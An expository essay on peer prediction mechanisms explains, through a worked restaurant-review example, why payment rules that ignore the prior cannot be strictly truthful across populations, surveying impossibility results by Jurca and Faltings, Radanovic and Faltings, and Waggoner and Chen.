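# Detail-free incentive compatibility: why payments that ignore the prior are hard to make strictly truthful

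## What does it mean for a payment to be truthful without knowing the prior?

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. The usual example is a restaurant guide that asks diners whether their meal was good or bad but can't find out what they really thought. Forming an opinion takes some effort, and the benefit goes mostly to strangers. A diner may also misreport her opinion because she is friends with the owner or doesn't want her favourite restaurant to fill up. A flat fee per review will bring in more reviews, but it gives nobody a reason to write true ones. Peer review, image labelling and surveys about people's own crimes have the same problem.

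The company does have several diners who ate at the same restaurant. Their experiences are somewhat correlated, so it can pay each diner according to how her answer compares with another's. If it knows how common bad meals are, and how strongly one diner's bad meal predicts another's, it can set payments that make honesty each diner's single best response when the others are honest. Without that knowledge, it has to use a payment formula that ignores these facts. Economists call such formulas "detail-free", and much of the theory concerns how little they can achieve.

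### Signals, priors and strict incentives

A participant's signal is the private observation or opinion that she is asked to report. In the simplest version, the signal is 0 for a bad meal and 1 for a good one. Real experiences vary more than this, which can matter. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Monroe (2025) gave participants signals on a continuous scale but only two possible reports, and found that most equilibria of several well-known mechanisms no longer held. Most of the theory nonetheless assumes that signals and reports match one to one.

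The prior is the joint probability distribution of everybody's signals before anyone has eaten. "Joint" means that it covers how signals go together as well as how common each one is. Suppose that in 100 random pairs of diners, 10 pairs both had a bad meal, 60 both had a good one and 30 were split. Those proportions are a complete prior for two people, and they imply that a quarter of diners have a bad meal.

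A diner's posterior is what she expects of other diners after her own meal. If her signal is 0, she believes that another diner, her peer, also has signal 0 with probability 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. If her signal is 1, that probability is 0.15/0.75 = 0.2. So a bad meal raises her estimate that her peer ate badly from 0.25 to 0.4, but she still thinks it more likely that her peer ate well.

The two posteriors in this example differ, as strict truthfulness requires. Stochastic relevance is the condition that different signals lead a participant to different posteriors about her peers. If the diner had the same beliefs about everyone else after a good meal as after a bad one, any payment rule based on reports would give each report the same expected payment after either meal, so she could not strictly prefer one report after a good meal and the other after a bad one.

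The standard of honesty in this field is an equilibrium. A strategy is a rule that takes a participant from signals to reports, and a Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies such that nobody can raise her expected payment by changing her own, given her posterior and what the others do. Write t(r, x) for the payment to a diner who reports r when her peer reports x, and P(x | s) for the probability she gives to signal x in her peer when her own signal is s. The payment is strictly truthful if, for every signal s and every other report r,

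Σₓ P(x | s) · t(s, x) > Σₓ P(x | s) · t(r, x).

The sum runs over the peer's signals because we assume the peer reports hers honestly. With ≥ in place of >, the payment is only weakly truthful, meaning that no lie pays more than honesty but some may pay the same.

Weak truthfulness is easy to achieve. If every diner gets one dollar whatever she writes, no lie earns her more than the truth. *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2012) mentions this scheme in a footnote as the simple solution for anyone who does not need strictness. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), which introduced peer prediction, points out that with no payments at all, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is every other way of answering. A diner on a flat fee is indifferent between honest and dishonest reviews, so a friendship with the owner is enough to decide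 what she writes.

The word "truthful" often has the weak meaning. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) defines it with ≥ and notes that a constant score of 1 therefore counts as truthful, although it does not respond at all to how hard a participant works. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) similarly defines a mechanism as truthful if honest reporting maximises each participant's expected payment, a condition that a flat fee meets. The impossibility results in this field concern strict truthfulness, because a flat fee is weakly truthful whatever the prior.

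### The peer prediction method, with the prior in hand

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser built their method on an older tool, the scoring rule, which is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is in. Zhang and Chen (2014), in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction*, trace such rules to G. W. Brier's work of 1950 on weather forecasts. A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the forecaster's true belief maximises her expected score. The quadratic rule is one of these. If the forecast gives probability y(x) to the outcome x that occurs, the score is

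2·y(x) − Σ y²,

twice the probability on the actual outcome minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. To see that it is strictly proper, let p be the forecaster's true belief. Her expected score comes to Σ p² − Σ (p − y)². Her forecast affects only the second term, which is the squared distance between what she believes and what she says, and that distance is zero only when she says what she believes.

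The diner reports only 0 or 1. The company knows the prior, so it works out the forecast that a diner with that signal would make about her peer, and scores that forecast against the peer's report. A report of 0 stands for the forecast "0.4 bad, 0.6 good", whose squares sum to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. The payment is then 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28 if the peer also reports 0, and 1.2 − 0.52 = 0.68 if the peer reports 1. A report of 1 stands for "0.2 bad, 0.8 good", whose squares sum to 0.68, so the payment is 0.4 − 0.68 = −0.28 if the peer reports 0 and 1.6 − 0.68 = 0.92 if the peer reports 1.

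| Report | Peer reports 0 | Peer reports 1 | Expected payment after a bad meal | Expected payment after a good meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bad) | 0.28 | 0.68 | **0.52** | 0.60 |
| 1 (good) | −0.28 | 0.92 | 0.44 | **0.68** |

The last two columns give the average payments under the diner's posterior. After a bad meal, honestly reporting 0 earns 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.52 on average, while lying earns 0.44. After a good meal, honestly reporting 1 earns 0.2 × (−0.28) + 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.68, while lying earns 0.60. Honesty earns 0.08 more in both cases, which is the squared distance between the two forecasts, (0.4 − 0.2)² + (0.6 − 0.8)².

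Paying for simple agreement would not make honesty the best choice. If the company pays a dollar whenever two diners' reports match, a diner who had a bad meal has a 0.4 chance of matching if she tells the truth and a 0.6 chance if she lies. Miller and colleagues give the example of an eBay seller with a stellar record, where a buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. Scoring the forecast removes the problem because the company has already accounted for bad meals being rare.

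The argument holds for any number of signals and any strictly proper rule. Miller and colleagues prove that if the reference rater (their name for the peer) is honest and the prior satisfies stochastic relevance, then honesty is the unique best report. Their example uses a logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a buyer is happy with it 85% of the time if the quality is high and 45% if it is low. An unhappy buyer estimates a 0.54 chance that the next buyer is happy, and a happy buyer estimates 0.71. The unhappy buyer's expected score is −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one.

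Even a small strict gap is useful because the designer can enlarge it. Multiplying every payment by the same positive number scales the gap and leaves the best report unchanged. If a diner stands to gain 50 cents from flattering the owner after a bad meal, a gap of 8 cents will not stop her, but payments more than 6.25 times as large will. Scaling can also make effort worthwhile. A diner who forms no opinion does best to write "good", which earns 0.62 on average, while one who pays attention and reports honestly earns 0.25 × 0.52 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 0.64. If paying attention costs her ten cents, the company has to scale the payments by more than five. The company can also add 0.28 (scaled up in the same way) to every entry so that nobody ever owes money. These changes don't help with a flat fee, because its gap is zero and multiplying it still gives zero.

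The table relies on two assumptions. The first is that peers are honest. If every diner wrote "good" regardless of the meal, each would collect 0.92 and none would gain by switching, so dishonest reporting is an equilibrium too. The second is that people care about their average payment. If the company paid a bonus only to diners who score above 0.9, everyone would write "good", because only one cell of the table qualifies. Miller and colleagues suggested turning the score into the probability of winning a fixed prize, and Zhang and colleagues proved that such a lottery keeps honesty optimal for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one.

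### Where the prior enters

The quadratic formula itself doesn't depend on the prior. The prior came in when the company translated "0" into a forecast of 0.4 and "1" into a forecast of 0.2. Those two forecasts determine all four payments, which make reporting 0 the better choice exactly when the diner thinks her peer has more than a 0.3 chance of a bad meal. This cut-off separates the two posteriors because it lies halfway between them.

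Now suppose the company uses the same table for a worse restaurant, where 60% of diners have a bad meal. A diner who had a bad meal believes there is a 0.7 chance that her peer did too, and a diner who had a good meal believes there is a 0.45 chance that her peer had a bad one. Both posteriors are above 0.3. The diner who had a good meal now expects 0.50 from writing "bad" and 0.38 from writing "good", so she lies, and every report the company receives is "bad".

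Miller and colleagues expected that designers could usually estimate the prior from past ratings. In their sketch, a site sorts products into nine types by their share of favourable ratings, from 10% to 90%, and counts how often each type has occurred. It then updates with each new report; in their example, one favourable rating raises the predicted chance of another from 0.5 to 0.59. Witkowski and Parkes object that this assumes the past ratings were honest. If people were truthful without the mechanism, nobody needs it, and if they were not, the estimate is wrong. This dilemma seems slightly too strict to me, because a site might once have paid for a small, carefully audited sample, but it does apply to an ordinary site with years of unpaid reviews. Zhang and Chen add that a designer who asks a question for the first time has no past reports to estimate from.

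### Detail-free payments and the order of the quantifiers

A mechanism is detail-free if its payment formula depends only on what participants report and never on the prior. The property is also called knowledge-free, knowledge-independent or universal. In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) write that such mechanisms "require no knowledge of the prior". The property is easy to satisfy on its own, since a flat fee is detail-free. It is harder to combine with strict truthfulness, and the exact claim depends on whether "for every prior" comes before or after "there is a payment formula".

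In the original form of peer prediction, the designer knows the prior and can choose a payment formula to suit it. If the prior satisfies stochastic relevance, some formula makes honesty strictly best. For a detail-free guarantee, the designer must choose the formula without knowing the prior, and that one formula must make honesty strictly best for every prior in some stated class.

A claim that a payment is strictly truthful depends on the class of priors it covers. The widest natural class is every prior that satisfies stochastic relevance. A narrower one contains the self-predicting priors, under which participants who hold an answer think a peer is more likely to hold it than other participants do. Both restaurants above have self-predicting priors. In the first, diners who had a bad meal assign probability 0.4 to a peer having had one too, while the other diners assign 0.2. In the worse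 restaurant, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.45. Diners who had a good meal likewise assign a higher probability to a peer's good meal than the others do. The payment table works in the first restaurant and fails in the other, so it is not strictly truthful over the self-predicting class. The impossibility theorems show that no other table could work in both.

The definition does not limit what the designer may ask. A minimal mechanism asks each participant only for her signal, but a detail-free payment formula can also use participants' predictions about one another or their answers to many similar questions. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* studies the setting with many questions. Two people each report on k tasks, every pair of signals comes from the same unknown joint distribution, and the payments depend only on the k pairs of reports.

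The designer no longer needs to know the prior, but participants are usually still assumed to know it. Zhang and Chen, for instance, assume that the prior is common knowledge among participants, while the payment functions must not depend on it. This can be plausible, since regulars at a restaurant may well know the local scene better than a company on another continent. If one formula makes honesty strictly best under every prior in the class, though, a diner needs to know only that the true prior is in the class, because a report that is strictly best under each candidate prior is also strictly best under any weighted average of them. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) goes further and assumes that neither the participants nor the principal who pays them knows the distribution of the correct labels or the participants' skills.

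### Wilson's criticism

Peer prediction took the goal of payment formulas that don't depend on the prior from economics. In a 1987 essay on trading, the economist Robert Wilson criticized game theorists for assuming too much common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. His example was one trader's probability assessment of another trader's preferences. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," he wrote. In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) made the same criticism of the literature on designing markets and institutions, and relaxed the assumption by letting participants' beliefs about one another vary more freely in the model.

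Economists came to use "Wilson doctrine" to mean that a well-designed mechanism should not depend on fine details such as probability distributions. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, calls its attribution to Wilson murky. Wilson was writing about what an analyst may assume when studying given trading rules, which is logically separate from requiring the rules themselves to be detail-free. Wilson told Carroll that he agreed with the doctrine in spirit and was surprised to get the credit.

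Carroll also describes an auction that shows what the doctrine is meant to prevent. Two buyers' private values for an object are sometimes identical, and the seller makes each buyer accept a side bet on whether the two reported values match. With the right stakes, the seller captures the whole gain from the sale. The auction is related to peer prediction, since both extract private information by comparing correlated reports, but it requires a seller who knows the distribution and is confident that the buyers know it too. Detail-free peer prediction doesn't require the designer to know the distribution, but it mostly still requires the participants to know it, so it meets perhaps half of what Wilson asked for.

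### Three ways for a population to vary

People sometimes say that a mechanism should work for "diverse" or "heterogeneous" populations, and they can mean quite different things.

They may mean that the designer faces one of many possible populations and does not know which. The diners at the good restaurant and those at the bad one are two such populations. Within each, all diners are alike and agree on the prior. A detail-free guarantee covers this variation between populations, which does not require diners in the same population to differ in taste or belief.

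They may mean that participants play different roles within one shared prior. Miller and colleagues consider raters who are systematically harsher than others, film-goers who like action films and dislike romantic comedies, and a review panel of economists and computer scientists. Everybody agrees on the probabilities, which depend on each participant's role. Suppose the diner's peer is a professional critic who dislikes 40% of meals. The diner gives the critic a 0.55 chance of a bad meal after her own bad one and 0.35 after a good one. Both exceed the old table's cut-off of 0.3, so she would write "bad" in both cases. A company that knows the roles can make honesty strictly optimal again by writing a new table for the diner, with the cut-off at 0.45, and a separate one for the critic.

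Or they may mean that participants disagree about the prior. One diner thinks the kitchen is reliable, while another, having read different reviews, thinks it is dreadful. Kong and Schoenebeck allow for this in their general model by giving each participant her own joint distribution. Miller and colleagues use the example of a new grant programme on an unfamiliar topic, where the programme officer and the reviewers each form their own view of how good the proposals will be. A reviewer who expects the official forecast to misstate her beliefs may distort her report to bring the forecast closer to them.

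Witkowski and Parkes distinguish between participants having different beliefs and the designer not knowing those beliefs. A designer who knows what each participant believes can compute a forecast for each of them and pay accordingly, even if no two of them agree. The problem is hard when beliefs are both different and private, because the designer can't tell from a reported signal which forecast to score.

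## Why can no fixed payment for an answer alone be truthful in every population?

The payment table for the good restaurant, where a quarter of diners have a bad meal, failed in the worse one. No other table could work in both, and with two signals, a straight line on a graph shows why.

### One table has one switching point

Let q be the probability that a diner gives to her peer reporting 0, a bad meal. If the peer does report 0, the table pays the diner 0.28 for reporting 0 and −0.28 for reporting 1, a difference of 0.56 in favour of 0. If the peer reports 1, the difference is 0.68 − 0.92 = −0.24. Her expected gain from reporting 0 rather than 1 is therefore

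G(q) = 0.56·q − 0.24·(1 − q) = 0.8q − 0.24.

This line crosses zero at 0.3, the cut-off that separates the good restaurant's two posteriors, 0.2 and 0.4.

With two signals, every payment table makes the expected gain from reporting 0 rather than 1 a straight line in q, the probability that the peer reports 0. The gain is q·Δ₀ + (1 − q)·Δ₁, where Δ₀ is the extra pay from reporting 0 rather than 1 when the peer reports 0, and Δ₁ is the same difference when the peer reports 1. By choosing the payments, the company can tilt the line and move the point where it crosses zero, but it can't make the line cross zero more than once.

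Now take a restaurant that mirrors the good one. Of 100 random pairs of diners, 60 both have a bad meal, 10 both have a good one and 30 are split. A diner who eats badly there gives her peer a 0.8 chance of having eaten badly too, and a diner who eats well gives it 0.6. Both chances exceed 0.3, so everyone reports "bad". The diner who ate well expects a payment of 0.44 for reporting "bad" and only 0.20 for reporting "good".

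Moving the switching point does not help, because it must lie between 0.2 and 0.4 for the good restaurant and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the mirror restaurant. Even weak truthfulness would require the line to be at or above zero at 0.4 and at or below zero at 0.6, so it could not slope upwards. The line would also have to be at or below zero at 0.2 and at or above zero at 0.8, so it could not slope downwards. It must therefore be zero everywhere, which means that the company pays a diner the same amount whatever she writes.

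With three or more answers, a belief about the peer's answer is a list of probabilities, and a payment table divides these lists into regions, one for each best report. Frongillo and Witkowski, in *A Geometric Method to Construct Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms*, prove that the regions form a power diagram, a weighted version of a map that assigns each address to its nearest shop. The table is strictly truthful in a population if each signal leads to a belief inside that signal's region. The switching point is the border between two regions.

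### Any belief can follow any signal

The good restaurant and its mirror image are enough to rule out a table that works everywhere, but a wider range of populations shows how little the company could pay for. Dirichlet priors are useful here because they describe uncertainty about the share of people who have each signal. A Dirichlet prior has one positive number for each signal, and these numbers behave like counts of earlier diners. With counts (1, 3), where the first is for bad meals and the second for good ones, the chance that the next diner has a bad meal is 1/4. A diner who has a bad meal adds one to the first count, so her counts become (2, 3) and the chance that her peer has a bad meal is 2/5. After a good meal her counts are (1, 4) and the chance is 1/5. These are the beliefs in the good restaurant, so its prior can be read as a Dirichlet prior with counts (1, 3). The mirror restaurant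 has counts (3, 1).

Every Dirichlet prior is self-predicting. If the counts add up to S, a person who holds signal x believes a peer holds x with probability (count of x + 1)/(S + 1), while a person with any other signal puts that probability at (count of x)/(S + 1). Different signals therefore lead to different beliefs about a peer, so every Dirichlet prior also satisfies stochastic relevance. The failures below thus occur even though people's signals carry information about one another. Without that information, payments would fail even if the designer knew the prior.

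For any probability q strictly between 0 and 1, some Dirichlet prior leads a diner who has had a bad meal to give her peer probability q of a bad meal. Its counts for bad and good meals can be (q·n − 1, (1 − q)·n), with n large enough that q·n is more than 1. The bad meal raises the first count to q·n and the total to n. Another Dirichlet prior leads a diner to the same belief after a good meal. Its counts can be (q·n, (1 − q)·n − 1), with n large enough to keep the second count positive.

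Suppose a payment table is weakly truthful under every Dirichlet prior. The diner who reached q through a bad meal must not lose by reporting 0, so G(q) ≥ 0. The diner who reached q through a good meal must not lose by reporting 1, so G(q) ≤ 0. Hence G(q) = 0 for every q, so Δ₀ and Δ₁ are both zero. The payment can therefore depend on the peer's report but not on the diner's.

The same argument works with more than two signals. Take any two answers a and b, and any belief that gives every answer some probability. Under one Dirichlet prior, a person whose true answer is a holds that belief, and under another, a person whose true answer is b holds it. Truthful answers must be optimal under both priors, so a and b must earn the same on average under every such belief. This requires them to earn the same against each report the peer could make. John Ledyard's theorem about auctions and other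 allocation rules uses a related step, since it also starts from a rule that must work for every belief a participant might have.

### Two diners with the same belief and different meals

A strict guarantee fails more easily, because a single shared belief is enough to break it. Jurca and Faltings (2011) proved the impossibility this way in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions*. They considered questions whose answers may never be known, such as how much an economy would grow if the central bank raised interest rates, which it may never do. Their setting gives the designer some help. People answer in rounds, the designer publishes a running tally after each round, and the payment may depend on a person's answer, the answer of one other person in the same round, and the tally. All participants know the prior, but the designer does not.

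Two restaurants have Dirichlet counts of (2, 3) and (3, 2) for bad meals (reported as 0) and good meals (reported as 1). A bad meal at the first and a good meal at the second both update the counts to (3, 3), so both diners believe their peer has a 1/2 chance of a bad meal. Because the payment formula is the same at both restaurants, each report has the same expected payment for both diners. If reporting 0 earns strictly more, the diner who had the good meal lies, and if reporting 1 earns strictly more, the diner who had the bad meal lies. If the two reports earn the same, neither diner has a strict reason to be honest.

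| Counts before the meal | Belief after a bad meal | Belief after a good meal | Switching point needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 1/2 | 1/3 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| (3, 2) | 2/3 | 1/2 | between 1/2 and 2/3 |

Each belief in the table is the probability that the peer had a bad meal. With more than two answers, Jurca and Faltings raise the count of one answer by one, lower the count of another by one and leave the rest unchanged.

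Weak truthfulness is easier to achieve in this pair of restaurants than in the good restaurant and its mirror image. If a company pays a dollar whenever two reports match, the switching point is exactly 1/2. That payment is weakly truthful in both restaurants of this pair, because diners who believe 1/2 are indifferent and the others prefer to report honestly.

The published tally doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem asks for a formula that works under every prior whatever the tally happens to be, including priors that differ from it. A tally of honest reports would show how common each signal is, but not how strongly one diner's meal predicts another's. If the share of bad meals stays at a quarter but the counts of the good restaurant are multiplied by four, to (4, 12), diners have more experience behind their expectations, so one meal changes them less. After a bad meal a diner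 gives her peer a 5/17 chance of a bad meal, about 0.29, and after a good meal 4/17, about 0.24. Both are below 0.3, so the original table now makes everyone write "good".

As the multiple grows, the two beliefs approach 0.25 from either side, and only a table that switches at exactly 0.25 works for every multiple. In *Peer Truth Serum*, Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017) use such a sequence of priors to show that, under the payments they study, a person who believes exactly what the public tally shows must expect the same pay from every report. A designer with an accurate tally can therefore base payments on it. Jurca and Faltings responded to their theorem by accepting "helpful" reports, which may be false but move the tally towards the true shares.

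### Four inequalities and the limits of a single peer

A second proof, by Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, needs no shared belief. It compares a population with a relabelled copy of itself. The good restaurant and its mirror image satisfy their conditions, so their four inequalities can be written with the numbers already in hand. Strict truthfulness requires:

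- after a bad meal in the good restaurant, 0.4·Δ₀ + 0.6·Δ₁ > 0
- after a good meal in the good restaurant, 0.2·Δ₀ + 0.8·Δ₁ < 0
- after a bad meal in the mirror restaurant, 0.8·Δ₀ + 0.2·Δ₁ > 0
- after a good meal in the mirror restaurant, 0.6·Δ₀ + 0.4·Δ₁ < 0

Subtracting the last line from the first gives −0.2·Δ₀ + 0.2·Δ₁ > 0, so Δ₁ is larger than Δ₀. Subtracting the second from the third gives 0.6·Δ₀ − 0.6·Δ₁ > 0, so Δ₀ is larger than Δ₁, which is a contradiction.

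If there are signals other than 0 and 1, their terms cancel in the subtraction. The published proof swaps the beliefs of people who hold 0 and 1 and leaves everyone else's unchanged, so the resulting beliefs need not come from any one prior. Exchanging the two labels throughout the population fixes this, because the new beliefs come from the relabelled prior. They are still self-predicting, and the four inequalities don't change.

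These inequalities concern a payment that compares a diner with one peer. A company with thousands of reviews could compare her with everybody, but a lemma by Radanovic and Faltings reduces many peers to one. Suppose a payment based on the whole crowd's reports is truthful under all possible beliefs. Then we can pick one peer and, for each report that peer might make, average the payment over what the rest of the crowd might report alongside it. The averages form a table with only two inputs, the diner's report and the chosen peer's, and honesty is still the diner's best choice under it. So if no one-peer table is truthful for all beliefs, no payment based on the whole crowd is either.

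The averages depend on what the diner believes about the rest of the crowd. The proof holds those beliefs fixed and lets her belief about the chosen peer vary freely. That works if nothing restricts how people update, but according to a footnote in the paper, the lemma does not carry over to restricted updating. Yet the theorem that follows is also meant to cover self-predicting beliefs, which restrict how people update.

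Extra peers can help when the company has only a few populations to consider. No one-peer table is strictly truthful for both the good restaurant and its mirror image. Suppose instead that the company compares each diner with three peers, and that reporting 0 rather than 1 changes her payment by −2 if none of the three reports a bad meal, +5 if one does, −5 if two do and +2 if all three do. Under the Dirichlet priors (1, 3) and (3, 1), the diners' expectations are as follows.

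| Diner | Chance of 0, 1, 2 or 3 bad reports from three peers | Expected gain from reporting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Good restaurant, bad meal | 0.29, 0.34, 0.26, 0.11 | +0.09 |
| Good restaurant, good meal | 0.57, 0.29, 0.11, 0.03 | −0.23 |
| Mirror restaurant, bad meal | 0.03, 0.11, 0.29, 0.57 | +0.23 |
| Mirror restaurant, good meal | 0.11, 0.26, 0.34, 0.29 | −0.09 |

Honesty is strictly best for all four diners. The payment to each diner uses the other three diners' reports, which give the company a rough idea of which restaurant it is dealing with. With one peer, the gain from honesty changes linearly with the diner's belief, but with three it can curve and cross zero more than once.

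### Why a huge crowd does not help

However, basing the payment on more peers' reports still cannot make honesty strictly best for every Dirichlet prior. Faltings and colleagues, who repeat the argument from two Dirichlet priors, point out that after their different meals, the diner from the (2, 3) restaurant and the diner from the (3, 2) restaurant both hold the counts (3, 3), and so have the same beliefs about the entire make-up of the population. Given that make-up, everyone else's signals are independent draws from it, so the two diners also agree on the probability of every possible pattern of honest reports, however many peers report. Any payment based on those reports gives them the same expected earnings for each answer. Since their honest answers differ, at most one of them has a strict reason to be honest. Faltings and colleagues add that using a separate formula for each person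 would not help, as long as the designer doesn't know who holds which prior.

A very large crowd of honest diners would reveal the exact share of bad meals, but not the prior. A diner chooses her report before she knows that share, so her choice depends on which shares she considers likely. Those likelihoods come from the prior, and the crowd's reports show only one outcome drawn from it. Suppose the reviews show 40% bad meals. Under the counts (2, 3), the probability density of a share w is 12·w·(1 − w)², which is 1.73 at w = 0.4. Under (3, 2) it is 12·w²·(1 − w), or 1.15. The observed share favours the (2, 3) prior by odds of only three to two, and a million more reviews of the same restaurant would not change those odds. To learn the prior, the company would need to see many restaurants.

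The stronger conclusion about weak truthfulness also holds in a large crowd. Let g(w) be the extra pay for reporting 0 rather than 1 when the crowd's share of bad meals is w. Any pair of counts that are both above 1 can describe a diner's beliefs after a bad meal in one restaurant and after a good meal in another. Weak truthfulness therefore requires g to average zero under every such pair. This implies that g(w)·w·(1 − w) averages to zero against every power of w, and a bounded function with that property is zero, except perhaps on a set of shares with probability zero. So even when the company sees the whole population's answers, a payment that is weakly truthful for all Dirichlet priors can't depend on the diner's own answer.

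Dirichlet priors allow every share between 0 and 1, whereas *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) uses a model in which the population can be in only a finite number of states. The model has infinitely many respondents, who all know the prior and whose signals are independent given the state. The survey planner knows only how many answers are possible. The paper states that even in this model, a mechanism that asks people only for their signals can't make honesty an equilibrium, and that its proof differs from the one by Radanovic and Faltings.

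The paper's main tool is a lemma about which report must pay more in each state. Suppose there are two states and two signals, and holders of signal 0 give the first state a higher probability than holders of signal 1 do. If honesty is strictly best for both groups, reporting 0 must pay more than reporting 1 in the first state and less in the second. Otherwise, one group could expect to earn at least as much by imitating the other.

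Applied to payments for answers alone, the lemma leads to a contradiction. At one restaurant, diners know that the long-run share of bad meals is either 20% or 40%, with equal odds. A diner who has a bad meal gives the 40% state a probability of 2/3, and one who has a good meal gives it 3/7. So if 40% of the reports are "bad", those who wrote "bad" must earn more. At another restaurant, the share is either 40% or 60%, also with equal odds. A diner who has a bad meal there gives the 40% state a probability of 0.4, and one who has a good meal gives it 0.6. So if 40% of the reports are "bad", those who wrote "good" must earn more. The company sees 40% in both cases and cannot tell whether the other possible share was 20% or 60%, so no fixed payment can meet both requirements.

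All of these proofs make the designer's task easier by assuming that everyone else is honest and that participants know the prior exactly. They show that no fixed payment is truthful in every population that satisfies stochastic relevance, even when the self-predicting condition is added. Truthful payments still exist for some collections of populations, and the three-peer payment is an example.

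### Reports of numbers

The same obstacle appears when people report measurements instead of choosing from a list. Kong, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2020), in *Information Elicitation Mechanisms for Statistical Estimation*, study a designer who wants to estimate an unknown average. Each participant holds one data point, equal to the average plus normally distributed noise. Participants share a normal prior about the average, but the designer doesn't know its centre or spread. They prove that no single payment rule based only on the reported data points makes honesty strictly best under every such prior, for any number of participants.

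A participant's best guess about other people's data lies between her own data point and the centre of the prior, and exactly halfway if the noise and the prior have the same variance. In that case, a participant who holds the number 10 when the prior is centred on 0 expects other data points to average 5. A participant who holds 4 when the prior is centred on 6 also expects 5, with the same uncertainty. Because the two have identical beliefs about everybody else's data, no fixed payment can give one a strict reason to report 10 and the other a strict reason to report 4.

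The obstacle disappears if the prior is completely flat, meaning that participants know nothing about the average before they see their own data. Each participant then expects other data points to centre on her own. For this case, Kong and colleagues give a payment that rewards a participant if her report is closer than a competitor's to a third person's report.

If participants must spend effort to obtain their data, even weak truthfulness is impossible without the flat prior. A flat fee no longer achieves it because a participant can collect the fee without taking the measurement.

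## Which populations defeat every payment rule, even one that knows the prior?

The proofs above rely on the company not knowing the prior. No single payment table works for both the good restaurant and its mirror image, but a company that knows which one it is dealing with can write a table that works. In some other populations, no table works even if the company knows the prior, because what one participant knows is unrelated to what anyone else will report.

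Suppose a restaurant serves fresh fish on half of its days and frozen fish on the rest. One diner, a fishmonger, can always taste the difference, and the other diners never can. The company asks them all whether the fish was fresh. Whether the others guess or always write "fresh", they answer the same way on both kinds of day. The fishmonger's expected payment for writing "fresh" is therefore the same on both kinds of day, and the same holds for writing "frozen". If "fresh" is her best answer on fresh days, it is also her best answer on frozen days.

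### A theorem about almost any question

Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that this problem arises whatever the designer asks. In their model, all participants share a prior over a finite set of states of the world, each of which settles every relevant fact. Each participant also has a partition, which sorts the states into groups. She learns which group contains the true state, and that group is her signal. The fish example has two states. The fishmonger's partition separates them, while everyone else's puts both in one group.

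The model also includes a query, which specifies which answers are truthful for each belief a participant might hold. Examples are "What did you taste?" and "How much snow will fall next year?", which requires someone with many weather observations to summarize them in one number. Truthful answers may pay the same as one another, but every untruthful answer must pay strictly less. The theorem excludes only trivial queries, for which a participant could truthfully give the same answer whatever she learned.

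In the proof, one participant, the expert, has a truthful answer that depends on her signal, and everyone else has a partition with a single group. The others receive the same signal in every state, so they behave the same way in every state, and the expert's expected payment for each answer never changes. If her truthful answer in one state is a best reply there, it is a best reply in every other state too. In at least one of those states that answer is untruthful, so honesty is not strictly best.

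### Ignorant designers and uninformative peers

Waggoner and Chen state the theorem for payments that do not depend on the prior, but the proof never uses this condition. Even if the company tailored its formula to the fishmonger's restaurant, the formula would still be the same on fresh and frozen days. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) uses the same construction to prove the result for payments that may depend on the prior. The 2013 paper describes peer prediction as truthful in every population if the designer knows the prior, but its comparison of mechanisms lists stochastic relevance as a requirement. That requirement is necessary, since peer prediction also fails in the fish example.

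This theorem differs from the one about Dirichlet priors, where the two people who held the same belief but had different honest answers were eating at different restaurants. A company that knew the restaurants could have used a different payment table for each. The fishmonger holds the same belief about her peers on two different days at the same restaurant, so knowing the prior does not help the company tell those days apart. The fish example alone leaves open the possibility that a fixed payment table works whenever one person's signal is informative about another's. The Dirichlet proofs rule that out, because signals in those populations always carry some of that information.

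### Where a designer who knows the prior can succeed

Zhang and Chen show that a designer cannot elicit people's signals if and only if two different signals lead to the same belief about all the other participants' signals taken together. Their requirement that these beliefs differ is a slightly weaker form of stochastic relevance than that of Miller and colleagues, who required each signal to lead to a different belief about any single peer's signal.

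A payment that uses two peers' reports can sometimes make honesty strictly best when a payment that uses only one can't. Suppose three people each hold a card marked 0 or 1, and the dealer chooses with equal odds among the four deals in which the number of 1s is even. Whatever a player holds, each of the other two is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, so a payment that compares her with one peer can't make honesty strictly best. But if she holds 0, the other two cards match, and if she holds 1, they differ. The company can pay her a dollar for reporting 0 when the other two reports match and a dollar for reporting 1 when they differ. If the others report honestly, she earns a dollar every time by being honest and nothing by lying.

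Zhang and Chen prove that stochastic relevance is necessary, and their proof generalises the fishmonger's case. If two signals lead a participant to the same belief about everyone else's signals, each action has the same expected payment after either signal. Her honest action after the first signal is then also a best reply after the second, even though it counts as untruthful there.

The proof holds whatever the designer asks for. The company could ask the fishmonger to predict the other diners' answers, but she would make the same prediction on both kinds of day. Several rounds of questions don't help either, because participants could submit complete plans for all the rounds in advance. The proof assumes that different signals call for different answers. If the company wants to know only whether the dish was fish or meat, the fishmonger's two signals call for the same answer, so it doesn't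 matter that her peers can't tell them apart.

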